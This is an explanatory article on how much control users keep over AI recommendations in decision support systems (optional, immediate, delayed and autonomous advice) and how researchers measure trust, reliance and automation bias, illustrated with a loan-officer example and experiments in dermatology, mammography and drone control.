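# User control over AI recommendations in decision support: optional, mandatory and autonomous advice, and their effects on trust

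## The levels of control a person can keep over AI advice

Decision support systems are computer programs that help people make decisions. Many now use an artificial intelligence model that takes in the facts of a case, such as a patient's scan or a borrower's finances, and produces a recommendation. The designer decides how much control the user keeps. The system can show the recommendation only when the user asks for it, show it with every case, hold it back until the user has made a first decision, or carry it out automatically. Researchers in psychology, engineering and computer science study how this choice affects people's trust in the system and their use of its advice, which do not always match.

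### One loan application

Suppose a loan officer at a bank is reviewing an application to borrow $20,000 for a delivery van. The officer has the application form, three years of accounts and a credit history. The bank also has a model that estimates the chance of default and turns the estimate into "approve" or "decline". For this applicant, it outputs "decline". What happens next depends on how much control the bank gives the officer over the model's advice.

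With on-demand advice, the screen shows the loan officer the file and a button, and the recommendation stays hidden unless the officer presses the button. The officer can choose never to see the recommendation, or can see a recommendation to reject the loan and approve it anyway. In either case, the bank follows the officer's decision.

With immediate advice (also called concurrent or one-step advice), the officer sees the model's output from the start. When the officer opens the file, "decline" is already there beside the accounts. The officer can disregard it and still makes the decision, but can't judge the applicant before seeing the advice, so nobody can know what the officer would have thought without the model.

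With delayed advice, or two-step advice, the officer again decides first. The officer reads the file, records "approve", and only then sees the model's recommendation, "decline". The officer can't avoid seeing the recommendation but can keep or change the original answer, and the bank acts on the final one. In a variant called conditional advice, the recommendation appears only when it differs from the officer's answer. If the officer had also entered "decline", no recommendation would have appeared, and an officer who knew the rule could infer that the model agreed.

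Under autonomous execution, the model's output goes straight into the bank's systems and the applicant gets a letter. The officer may see a log entry, a monthly summary, or nothing, and cannot refuse the decision beforehand. Systems differ in whether the officer can reverse it later or switch the system off. Delegation is similar, except that the officer chooses which files to hand over to the model.

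### What "mandatory" can mean

People call advice mandatory when the user cannot opt out, but this can mean that the user has to look at the advice, respond to it, or follow it.

At the bank, a must-look rule means that the recommendation always appears on the officer's screen. A must-answer rule means that the officer cannot close the file without clicking "accept" or "override", perhaps with a written reason. A must-follow rule means that bank policy forbids approving any loan the model has marked "decline". The must-look rule leaves the officer's authority intact, while the must-follow rule removes it. An officer who has to follow the model still signs the letter, but the arrangement is effectively autonomous execution with a person as the last step.

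Must-answer advice differs from the other levels because a system can force a click without getting the user's attention. Medication warnings in hospital software are a familiar example, since a prescriber often has to dismiss them before going on. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) notes that clinicians override many of these warnings. Frequent, unspecific warnings can wear down both attention and trust.

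Most experiments test only must-look advice, where participants have to see the AI's answer but can then give any final answer they choose. Must-follow advice is probably rare in the laboratory because researchers learn nothing from the choices of participants who have to obey. Findings about "mandatory advice" therefore usually concern advice that people were free to ignore, and it would be a mistake to apply them to a workplace where people have to follow the advice.

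### Ten levels, from undersea robots

The idea that control comes in degrees is older than current AI. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) wrote about remotely operated underwater vehicles in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. They wanted some of the benefits of automation before fully autonomous robots were possible. In his later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan adds that their levels of automation were a reply to the popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

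Later authors mostly reproduce a shortened list, which runs roughly like this:

1. The computer gives no help, and the human decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers the full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. The computer gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
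7. The computer acts, and always informs the human afterwards.
8. The computer acts, and informs the human only on request.
9. The computer acts, and itself determines whether to inform the human.
10. The computer decides everything and ignores the human.

The loan officer who gets immediate advice is at level 4. At level 6, a decline letter would go out at five o'clock unless the officer stopped it. At levels 7 to 10, the system acts autonomously, and the level depends on what the officer is told afterwards.

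On-demand advice has no obvious place here, partly because of an accident in copying. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, went back to the original three-page table. It had separate columns for the human's and the computer's actions, with arrows between them, and the human's actions included requesting options. The short list mainly describes what the computer does, so the request was lost. A revised version on PetroWiki, a reference site for petroleum engineers, still includes it at level 2, where the human asks the computer to suggest options.

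The next big revision, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), graded four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying the decision out. This fits the bank much better. Software may fetch the credit history and compute the risk with no human help, leave the decision to the officer, and then pay out the money automatically. A single number would have to average over these largely unrelated jobs.

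### Why a single scale has no place for delayed advice

Immediate and delayed advice differ only in the order of the steps. In both, the bank uses the same model on the same data, the model produces one recommendation, and the same officer makes the final decision. Both arrangements are level 4 on the 1978 list and get identical grades on all four functions of the 2000 version. This is because a scale from manual to automatic measures how much the machine does and how far it may go without permission, not the order of the steps.

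Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025), in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, sort designs for AI advice into four tiers, from fully human to fully automated. They put systems that require a judgement from the user before showing the AI's output in the same tier as ordinary recommendation systems. They reason that the machine's analysis and the person's analysis remain separate either way, so the person still has to make sense of a finished answer. An officer who has already worked through the accounts does seem to have done analysis that an officer with immediate advice might skip. But moving delayed advice down a tier would misdescribe the machine, which does the same amount of work in both cases.

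Of the work discussed here, Miller's (2005) *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, a paper for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, comes closest to including delayed advice. Miller pointed out that Sheridan's levels describe authority but give little detail about which task the machine is doing or what resources it controls. Miller then listed seven authority relationships. Under "Recommend", the machine proposes a plan and the human makes the final decision. Under "Monitor", the human starts planning and the machine only offers critiques or improvements, which looks a lot like delayed advice and even more like conditional advice. Miller ranks Monitor as a smaller grant of authority than Recommend, but the loan officer has the same authority whether advice is immediate or delayed. Monitor changes both who starts and how much planning the machine may do, while delayed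 advice only requires changing who starts.

The levels may also not run in order from less to more automation. Suppose the bank's system picks five applications out of sixty for the officer to read. This is level 3, narrowing the options, which is supposedly less automated than level 4, suggesting a single answer. Yet the officer never learns about the other fifty-five applications. Johnson and colleagues raise this concern about filtering and ask who really holds the power. They also note that the title of the 1978 table limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", a limit that later writers forgot when they applied the levels to whole systems. Sheridan never intended the levels as design guidance.

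The level of control a person has over AI advice is better described as an arrangement than as a number. The arrangement covers who moves first, what the person sees, what the person can refuse and who acts, and a designer can change any one of these without changing the others.

### The arrangements that experiments have used

Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet*, classified AI-assisted decision-making by the order in which the user and the AI act. They searched five databases for studies from 2013 to June 2023 and narrowed 3,770 results to 105 articles. For each article, they recorded the sequence of actions, such as the AI making a prediction, the user making a request, and the user deciding. Some articles tested several arrangements, so there were 131 sequences in all. They grouped these into seven patterns and a category for the rest.

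| Pattern | What happens | Sequences | Nearest level of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-first assistance | The AI's answer appears together with the case | 67 | Immediate advice |
| AI-follow assistance | The user answers, then sees the AI's answer | 28 | Delayed advice |
| Request-driven assistance | The user has to ask for an answer or for supporting information | 25 | On-demand advice, if asking is optional |
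| Secondary assistance | The AI gives related information, such as a risk category, and no answer to the decision itself | 16 | None, as there is no recommendation to take or refuse |
| User-guided adjustments | The user corrects the AI or changes its inputs | 9 | Can accompany any level |
| Delegation | The user or the AI hands the decision to the other | 9 | Autonomous execution, for cases the AI receives |
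| AI-guided dialogue | The AI asks for details step by step, then gives an answer | 6 | Usually immediate advice, after a conversation |

The counts add up to more than 131 because one sequence can contain several patterns.

Only three of the 131 sequences let users choose whether to request the AI's solution. Of the 25 sequences with requests, 14 involved requests for the solution itself, and the rest involved requests for supporting material such as explanations. In 11 of those 14, participants had to request the solution to get through the task. This requirement may give participants some time to think before the advice arrives, but they still have to look at it. One of the three optional cases was a house-hunting task, where participants could search the listings themselves or have the AI find a house that met the requirements.

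The delegation count also needs careful interpretation. It includes studies in which people handed a decision to an AI without seeing what it would choose, for example by giving it part of their money to invest, and studies in which the AI assigned the cases and passed some to the human. The count is weak evidence of how common autonomous systems are outside the laboratory, because Gomez and colleagues only included studies where people were actively engaged in the decision, which ruled out systems that run unattended.

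Immediate advice outnumbered delayed advice by 14 to 4 in healthcare studies, but delayed advice was slightly more common, by 8 to 7, in artificial laboratory tasks. This is probably because researchers often delay advice to measure its effect, since a recorded first answer lets them see whether the advice changed anything. Many experiments with delayed advice were therefore not meant to test the delay itself. Across the literature, immediate advice is much more common, and people without special training were the participants in 60 of the 108 tasks in the review.

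### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Research on organisations in the 1990s instead defined it as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party, and Wong and colleagues build on this definition for medical AI. The two definitions overlap, and researchers usually measure either with a questionnaire. Control matters here because it changes how much risk a person takes by using AI. A loan officer who can overrule every "decline" takes little risk by using the model, much less than one whose bank lets it run unattended. The same stated trust may therefore mean different things in the two situations.

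Reliance is what the person does with the advice, whether they follow it, move towards it, hand over the decision or reject it. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance, especially when the automation is too complex to understand completely, and that reliance is often a matter of degree. The officer might, for example, approve $12,000 instead of $20,000. Other factors also affect reliance. An officer who doubts the model may follow it because checking the accounts would take an hour. Another may think highly of the model but never press the button because they take pride in reading accounts unaided. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats trust as a psychological state and overreliance as a behaviour, and reports that the relationship between trust and reliance is not linear.

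Overreliance means accepting advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. Older work on automation called roughly the same two errors misuse and disuse. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of the ideal between them, in which people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. If the bank's model is right nine times in ten, an officer who always follows it overrelies in one case out of ten, and an officer who never follows it underrelies in the other nine. Whether more agreement with the AI is good or bad therefore depends on whether the advice people agreed with was correct.

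Some authors go further and define overreliance as the result of too much trust. It seems safer to leave the cause out of the definition, since one aim of the experiments is to find out whether trust drives reliance. Even without the cause, the definition requires a known right answer, which a working bank often lacks because it can't observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan.

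## How trust and reliance are measured at each level

Trust questionnaires work at every level of control because anyone who has used a system can say how much they trust it. Measures of reliance are harder to use across levels. Some need an initial decision, which the loan officer records only when the bank delays the advice, and others apply only to systems that act without approval.

### Trust questionnaires

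Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000) developed a questionnaire to measure trust in automated systems in general, and it later became the usual choice in research on AI. People rate twelve statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven include "The system is dependable", "I can trust the system" and "I am familiar with the system". Many researchers reverse the five distrust ratings, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and average all twelve into a single score.

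That single score may hide a difference between trust and distrust. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, showed 1,485 people in the United States two videos each, one of a chatbot and one of an automated car. In one video the AI performed well and in the other it failed. For instance, the failing chatbot said the sky was brown. Separate scores for trust and distrust fitted the ratings better than a single score. The two scores correlated at −0.70, so people who trusted an AI more usually distrusted it less, but not always. An average of all twelve ratings can therefore give the same middling score to a loan officer with no strong feelings about the model and to one who finds it dependable but stays wary of it.

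Körber's (2019) questionnaire is longer, with 19 statements. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) lists them all, including "I trust the system", "The system reacts unpredictably", "The developers take my well-being seriously" and "I have already used similar systems". Hiding the bank's recommendations behind a button might change the officer's rating of "I trust the system", but not the officer's past use of similar systems. If control affects only a few of the ratings, the effect could therefore be hard to see in a total over all 19.

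Some researchers ask a single question instead of twelve. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca and colleagues (2020) had people rate the statement "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food" from 1 to 5. A single question is cruder, but researchers can repeat it during the experiment to see whether trust changes. They often give a long questionnaire only at the end, when people have already taken or refused the advice, and those choices may partly shape the trust people report.

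### Agreement and switching

The simplest measure of reliance compares the user's final decisions with the AI's recommendations:

**agreement rate = final decisions that match the AI's answer ÷ all decisions**

The switch rate looks only at cases where the user's first answer differed from the AI's:

**switch rate = changes to the AI's answer ÷ all initial disagreements**

Suppose two loan officers each judge 100 applications, seeing the model's advice on each one only after giving a first answer. Officer A's first answer matches the advice in 70 cases and officer B's in 50. Both then switch to the model's answer in half of their disagreements, so A switches 15 times out of 30 and B switches 25 times out of 50. Their final agreement rates are 85% and 75%, although both switch at the same rate when the model disagrees with them.

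If nobody abandons a first answer that matches the AI's, the agreement rate is *a* + (1 − *a*) × *s*, where *a* is the share of first answers that already match and *s* is the switch rate. For User A, this gives 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.85. A high agreement rate can therefore come from a large *a*, which doesn't depend on the advice.

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (*Under what influence*, 2026) make this objection after analysing four studies of medical diagnosis with 330 clinicians. Agreement with the AI reached 81%, but their own measure of influence, how much closer the clinicians' answers came to the AI's between the first and final decisions, never exceeded 0.27. They also point out that the switch rate is less precise because it uses only the disagreements, which leaves fewer cases. It also doesn't show whether a switch was an improvement.

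### Overreliance and underreliance

To find out whether people were right to follow the advice, researchers need to know the correct answers:

**overreliance rate = wrong recommendations accepted ÷ wrong recommendations**

**underreliance rate = right recommendations rejected ÷ right recommendations**

These formulas look straightforward, but researchers disagree about which cases to include, and this can reverse the result. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 223 dermatologists judge whether skin lesions in 24 images were benign or malignant, first alone and then with an AI's advice. The AI gave the wrong answer for five of the 24. Their counts cover every combination of right and wrong:

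| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 543 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1,245 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 139 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 82 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 487 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 6 |
| Right | Right | Right | 2,847 |

When every case is counted, the dermatologists ended with a wrong answer in 625 of the 1,115 cases where the AI was wrong, an overreliance rate of 56%. They ended with a wrong answer in 1,251 of the 4,237 cases where the AI was right, an underreliance rate of 30%. By this count, they seem too ready to follow the AI.

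If only disagreements count, the picture changes completely. The dermatologists gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one in 82 of 569 cases, which is 14%. They kept a wrong answer against the AI's right one in 1,245 of 1,384 cases, which is 90%. Now they seem far too reluctant to follow it. The difference in overreliance comes from the 543 cases in which the doctor had made the mistake before seeing the AI's advice. (Küper and colleagues also counted answers near the middle of their scale as wrong, so some of these first answers were undecided rather than mistaken.)

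Counting only the cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice gives a better idea of the advice's effect. With immediate advice, people give no first answer, so researchers can only count every case. The resulting overreliance rates are therefore not comparable with rates based on disagreements in experiments with delayed advice.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, gives formulas that divide both overreliance and underreliance errors by all initial disagreements, whether the advice was right or wrong. This would change the dermatologists' overreliance rate from 14% to about 4% and their underreliance rate from 90% to about 64%. Ten of the experiments used *relative AI reliance*, the share of wrong first answers that people corrected after right advice, and nine used *relative self-reliance*, the share of right first answers that people kept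 after wrong advice. The dermatologists scored 10% and 86% on these two measures. For disagreements with only two possible answers, relative AI reliance is 100% minus the underreliance rate, and relative self-reliance is 100% minus the overreliance rate.

### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice:

**weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)**

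Suppose the loan officer first puts the chance of default at 40%, the model estimates 60%, and the officer settles on 50%. The weight of advice is (50 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.5. An officer who stays at 40% scores 0, and one who adopts the model's 60% scores 1. Moving away from the advice, to 30%, gives −0.5. If the officer's first estimate equals the model's, the formula divides by zero and the score is undefined.

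Published versions of the formula differ. Küper and colleagues limit scores to between −1 and 1. Campagner and colleagues ignore plus and minus signs, so the officer who moves away to 30% would score the same 0.5 as the officer who moves to 50%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* prints the fraction upside down, which would turn 0.5 into 2.

A mean weight of advice of 0.5 may come from people who always move halfway towards the advice, or from people who adopt it completely in half of the cases and ignore it in the rest. When the choice is between "approve" and "decline", people can't move halfway, so the switch rate is the better measure.

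### Which measures exist at which level

| Level of control | What researchers can measure | What they cannot measure |
|---|---|---|
| On-demand advice | Request rate, and agreement on requested cases and overall | Switch rate and weight of advice, unless the user answers before asking |
| Immediate advice | Agreement rate, and overreliance and underreliance over all cases | Switch rate and weight of advice |
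| Delayed advice | All the measures for immediate advice, plus switch rate and weight of advice | Request rate |
| Conditional advice | Agreement rate and switch rate | The effect of seeing the AI confirm one's answer |
| Autonomous execution | Delegation, monitoring and intervention | Acceptance of individual recommendations |

Delayed advice allows the most measures. Of the 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used delayed advice and four used immediate advice, with some using both. With immediate advice, researchers can measure the effect on the group by comparing participants with a group that has no AI, but they can't tell which individuals changed their minds. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people without advice judged 46% of meals correctly, and people with immediate advice judged 72% correctly.

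On-demand advice has an additional measure, the request rate, which is the share of cases in which the user requests advice. Suppose a loan officer requests advice in 26 of 100 cases and follows it in 24. In the other 74, the officer's decision matches the hidden recommendation 62 times. The request rate is 26%. Agreement is 24 ÷ 26, or 92%, on the requested cases, and (24 + 62) ÷ 100, or 86%, overall.

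The 92% is misleading because the officer chose those 26 cases, which creates a selection effect. People may ask for advice when they are unsure or already mean to use it, and they are then more likely to accept it than in a randomly chosen case. If officers who received advice immediately agreed with it 88% of the time, a researcher comparing the two rates would conclude that on-demand advice increases reliance. But overall agreement is lower with on-demand advice, and the officer saw only 26 recommendations.

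The 86% does not measure reliance either, since users cannot rely on a recommendation they never see. The officer relied on the model in at most 24 cases. If the officer would have reached the same answer alone in 13 of them, the advice changed only 11 decisions. Researchers can check this by having users record their own answer before they ask for the model's.

With autonomous execution, there is no recommendation to accept. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, list behaviours that researchers can record instead. They include delegation, intervention (overriding the automation) and response time after an alert. The corresponding rates are:

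**delegation rate = cases handed over ÷ cases the user could have handed over**

**intervention rate = actions the user stops or reverses ÷ actions the system takes**

Monitoring is how often, or for how long, the user checks on the system. It helps explain a low intervention rate, which could mean that the officer read every decline letter and found no mistakes, or that the officer hasn't opened the log for a month.

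### Whether stated trust predicts reliance

In early research, Muir and Moray found a high correlation between operators' trust in automation and their use of it in a control task. Operators also monitored the automation less when they trusted it more. A later literature review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), found that the average correlation between trust and dependence across people was "quite low". As automation became more reliable, trust ratings also rose twice as fast as people's actual dependence on it.

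Among Küper and colleagues' dermatologists, trust explained 5.8% of the variation in weight of advice, a correlation of about 0.24. Spillner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 in another experiment. Ranes and colleagues studied 17 military aviators in a simulated flight task and found that neither their general tendency to trust technology nor their trust after each trial predicted their use of the automation, though a study this small was likely to detect only a strong relationship. The type of task and the workload did affect their use of it.

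Combining groups can also create a correlation that does not exist within them. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI, trust and agreement with the AI correlated at 0.425 across all participants, but at −0.35, −0.17 and −0.35 within the three explanation conditions. This can happen when some versions of a system produce both more trust and more agreement, even though the more trusting people in each group agree with the AI less.

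The strongest recent evidence for a link between trust and reliance comes from the preliminary study in *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026). Sixty people answered science questions and 20 doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms, each working through 30 problems. For each problem, they gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, made a final decision and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Srinivasan and Thomason compared each rating with what the person did on the next problem, so the trust rating came before the behaviour it was meant to predict. Across the three versions of the experiment, the correlation between trust and the switch rate ranged from 0.80 to 0.95.

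These figures are not comparable with Küper and colleagues' 0.24. Srinivasan and Thomason pooled everyone's disagreements and calculated one switch rate for each trust rating, so the correlation is calculated from at most eleven averages. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual decisions. Suppose people switch 20% of the time when their trust is 2, 50% when it is 5 and 80% when it is 8, with equal numbers of decisions at each rating. The three averages correlate perfectly with trust, but the correlation between trust and individual decisions is only 0.49. Pooling also mixes changes in one person's trust with lasting differences between people. The experiment is good evidence that switching rises with trust, but it doesn't show that a trust rating can predict what a particular person will do.

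### Why higher trust is not in itself a good result

Trust in an AI is useful when it matches how trustworthy the system really is, which Scharowski and colleagues call *warranted trust*. They note that distrust of a poor system is warranted too. A designer can't tell from a questionnaire score alone whether the trust or distrust a change produces is warranted.

Buçinca and colleagues showed that choosing a design by trust ratings can mean choosing the one that makes the AI's errors harder to catch. Their participants judged whether meals contained more than a certain percentage of fat, and saw two kinds of explanation for the AI's advice: a list of ingredients the AI had recognised, and four pictures of meals it considered similar. People trusted the AI more with the ingredient lists, rating it 3.68 out of 5, compared with 3.44 with the pictures. When the AI was wrong, they answered correctly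 only 48% of the time with the lists, compared with 63% with the pictures. When the AI was right, there was no significant difference.

More reliance can still improve accuracy. When there are two possible answers and the user and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. A user who switches more often without telling good advice from bad will therefore become more accurate if the AI is right in more than half of the disagreements, and less accurate if it is right in fewer. In Küper and colleagues' experiment, the AI was right in 71% of disagreements. The dermatologists' final answers were 65% correct, and copying the AI every time would have made them 79% correct. Dermatologists who trusted the AI more corrected more of their own mistakes, but they also gave up more right answers when the AI was wrong.

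Srinivasan and Thomason found the same trade-off among doctors, who accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Srinivasan and Thomason then had the AI add an explanation supporting its answer when a user's trust was below 5 out of 10, which reduced underreliance in those cases by 13–31%. When trust was above 8, the AI gave reasons why its answer might be wrong, which reduced overreliance by 10–23%. Both changes made final decisions more accurate. The method depended on users rating their trust after every problem, because Srinivasan and Thomason could not accurately predict high or low trust from users' behaviour alone.

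## Advice shown at once with every case

A loan officer who sees the advice "decline" before reading the accounts will read them with that advice in mind. This can change the outcome even if the officer doesn't particularly trust the model.

### How an early answer affects a decision

The recommendation can act as an anchor. A loan officer who would have put the chance of default at 40% might say 50% after seeing the model's estimate of 60%, without deciding to rely on the model. The anchor may also affect what the officer reads. An officer who has seen "decline" may look for late payments and skim the pages that show growing sales. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier findings that people concentrate on the information a system highlights and overlook information that contradicts it.

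Accepting advice also takes less effort than checking it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify. If so, they check least when errors are hardest to spot.

An officer who sees a recommendation with every file may also stop judging each recommendation and adopt a general rule, such as "the model is usually right". The rule saves effort and works well on average if the model is good, but it doesn't help the officer identify the wrong recommendations. Kupfer and colleagues explain this with the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion from the 1980s. According to the theory, people with enough time and motivation weigh the information itself, while others rely on simple cues, such as the credibility of the source.

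Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without much thought and to disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. It differs from overreliance, which is accepting wrong advice for any reason. For example, an officer overrelies if they study the accounts but still agree with a wrong "decline" because the case is hard. This is not automation bias, because the officer thought about the case. Accepting every recommendation unread is automation bias, even if the model makes no mistakes.

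Researchers can't directly observe whether people accept advice without thinking, so they often count the cases where wrong advice replaced a correct judgement. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) did this with 28 pathology experts, who also judged the cases on their own, and found a rate of about 7%. The AI still improved the experts' overall performance. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, though there may have been too few of them to detect a difference.

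### Better discrimination or a lower threshold

A recommendation could help people tell right answers from wrong ones, or it could just make them readier to say yes. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates the two. It uses the hit rate *H*, the share of true cases in which a person says yes, and the false alarm rate *F*, the share of false cases in which the person says yes:

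**sensitivity: *d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)**

**criterion: *c* = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]**

The function *Z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity is the ability to tell true cases from false ones. The criterion is how much evidence a person needs before saying yes, and a lower number means they need less.

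Suppose two loan officers each try to identify future defaulters among 200 applicants, of whom 100 will default. Officer A flags 93 of the defaulters and 31 of the good payers. Officer B flags 69 defaulters and 7 good payers. Both have a sensitivity of about 2 and judge 162 applicants correctly, so neither sensitivity nor accuracy distinguishes them. Their criteria differ, at about −0.5 for officer A and 0.5 for officer B, so officer A turns away more good customers and officer B lends to more people who won't repay.

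Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used this method with 290 people in the United Kingdom. Participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme connected some of them. They did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. One group had no AI. Three received recommendations that were right 70% of the time, in different formats, and the fifth could explore evidence and uncertainty but got no recommendation.

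| What participants saw | Change in criterion compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations | −0.21 |
| Evidence to explore, without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

None of the designs significantly affected accuracy or sensitivity, which is how well people could tell whether a theme was present. The recommendations did make people more willing to say that a theme was present, and this shift was largest in the group that also received explanations.

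A lower threshold is not always worse, although Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias". They estimated a very cautious baseline criterion of 1.16, and even the largest shift would only reduce it to 0.82. For someone with a sensitivity of 1, that would raise the hit rate from 25% to 37% and the false alarm rate from 5% to 9%. Many people would accept this trade-off in a word puzzle. It would be much more worrying in Benk and Miller's introductory example, where a forensic analyst's "yes" identifies a suspect.

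The shift also has more than one possible cause. The average criterion may have fallen because people demanded less evidence for every puzzle, or because they copied an AI that answered yes more often than they did. In the groups with a recommendation alone or with an explanation, the criterion fell between the first ten puzzles and the last ten, as one would expect if people gradually formed a general rule about the AI. The recommendations did save time. People who got only a recommendation averaged 29 seconds per puzzle, compared with 49 seconds for people who explored the evidence without one.

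### Trying to make people check

If people accept immediate advice because checking is tedious, a warning might persuade them to check more. Kupfer and colleagues tested this with 93 people, mostly psychology students, who acted as recruiters. For each of two jobs, a dashboard rated ten applicants, and participants chose the best five. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it failed to recognise an academic title. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

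One group got basic instructions. Another was also warned that similar systems make errors and told to check the dashboard's ratings. A third was told that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it afterwards.

The warning led to more checking on some measures. In the first task, people who received it opened an average of 15 pages of detailed information, compared with 8 in the group with basic instructions. But they did not choose significantly better applicants. Out of five possible correct choices, they averaged 4.39 in each task, while the group with basic instructions averaged 4.10 in the first and 4.46 in the second. Scores this high left little room for improvement. The reminder about responsibility had no significant effect on checking or choices.

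People who received the warning rated their own decisions more highly, at 4.26 out of 5 compared with 3.72. But two of the four statements they rated were about checking, such as "I considered all the information before making a decision," so the higher score may partly reflect the extra pages they opened rather than greater confidence.

Across all participants, those who opened more of the applicants' pages chose better, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.36 in the two tasks. Checking may have caused the better choices, or careful people may both check more and choose better. Because everyone saw the dashboard's ratings, the experiment can't show how much people would have checked without them.

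### Experienced readers and wrong advice

Professionals can also lose accuracy when immediate advice is wrong. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten people who read mammograms for the NHS Breast Screening Programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. The results appeared in the journal *Radiology* in July 2026 and are reported in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The readers judged the images first without AI and then, six weeks later, with an AI that marked suspicious areas.

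The final analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the AI failed to mark. The readers found a median of 71% of these cancers when working alone and 39% with the AI. They seem to have taken the absence of a mark as advice that there was no cancer.

Wrong marks on healthy images had no such effect. The readers correctly cleared 39% of these images with the AI, compared with 21% without it. This may be because readers can examine and dismiss a falsely marked spot, whereas a missing mark gives them no hint of where to look. Readers may also have become more reluctant to say "cancer" in general between the two rounds, since both changes mean that they suspected it less often. The round without AI always came first, so the AI may not be the only reason.

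The eye-tracking results suggest that the readers kept looking. On the cancers that the AI missed, they made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it, and each fixation was slightly shorter with the AI. These changes were small compared with the drop in cancers found. Some readers may have looked directly at a tumour and dismissed it. This would fit earlier research, cited by Kupfer and colleagues, in which people examined the information they needed but still followed wrong advice.

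The AI's suggestions were wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, a far higher share than one would expect in routine screening. The results therefore show how much damage a wrong suggestion can do, but they are weak evidence of how often such damage occurs in a clinic.

### Advice that people have to follow

In all of these experiments, participants could reject the advice. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) removed that freedom for some participants. In the study, 274 people watched ten 40-second videos of an autonomous delivery drone. Each video ended in an emergency, such as strong wind or a low battery, and participants had seven seconds to choose an action that would save the drone. Everyone saw six actions, including flying higher and landing immediately. Depending on the group, the AI left one, two, four or all six selectable and greyed out the rest.

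People with one selectable action made more correct decisions than any other group, and made them faster. This was almost guaranteed, because the correct action was always selectable in the nine emergencies that counted towards the score, so someone with one option could fail only by not choosing it in time. The tenth emergency had no solution, so that everyone would experience a crash.

Faas and colleagues did not vary the AI's accuracy, so the experiment can't show how people perform when a restrictive AI makes mistakes. When the AI leaves only one option, though, nobody can do better than the AI. If it had allowed only a wrong action in three of ten emergencies, even an expert pilot would have lost three drones.

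People restricted to one option also reported less autonomy than every other group, and rated the task as less meaningful than people with two or six options did. The estimated gap in autonomy between people with one option and those with six was 0.45 points on a seven-point scale after the first emergency and 0.95 after the fifth. The gap in meaningfulness grew from 0.31 after the first emergency to 0.71 after the ninth. The number of options did not significantly affect how much fun people had.

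Two options were enough to remove most of the difference. People with two, four and six options did not differ significantly in autonomy or meaningfulness. A designer might therefore rule out the worst actions and leave people a real choice among the rest. But Faas and colleagues point out that this finding could also encourage designers to offer pseudo-choices, which make people feel autonomous while giving them almost no influence.

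Among the people with at least two options, those who felt more autonomous also made more correct decisions. Feeling autonomous may have improved their performance, but success may also have made them feel more in control, since they learned after every emergency whether they had saved the drone.

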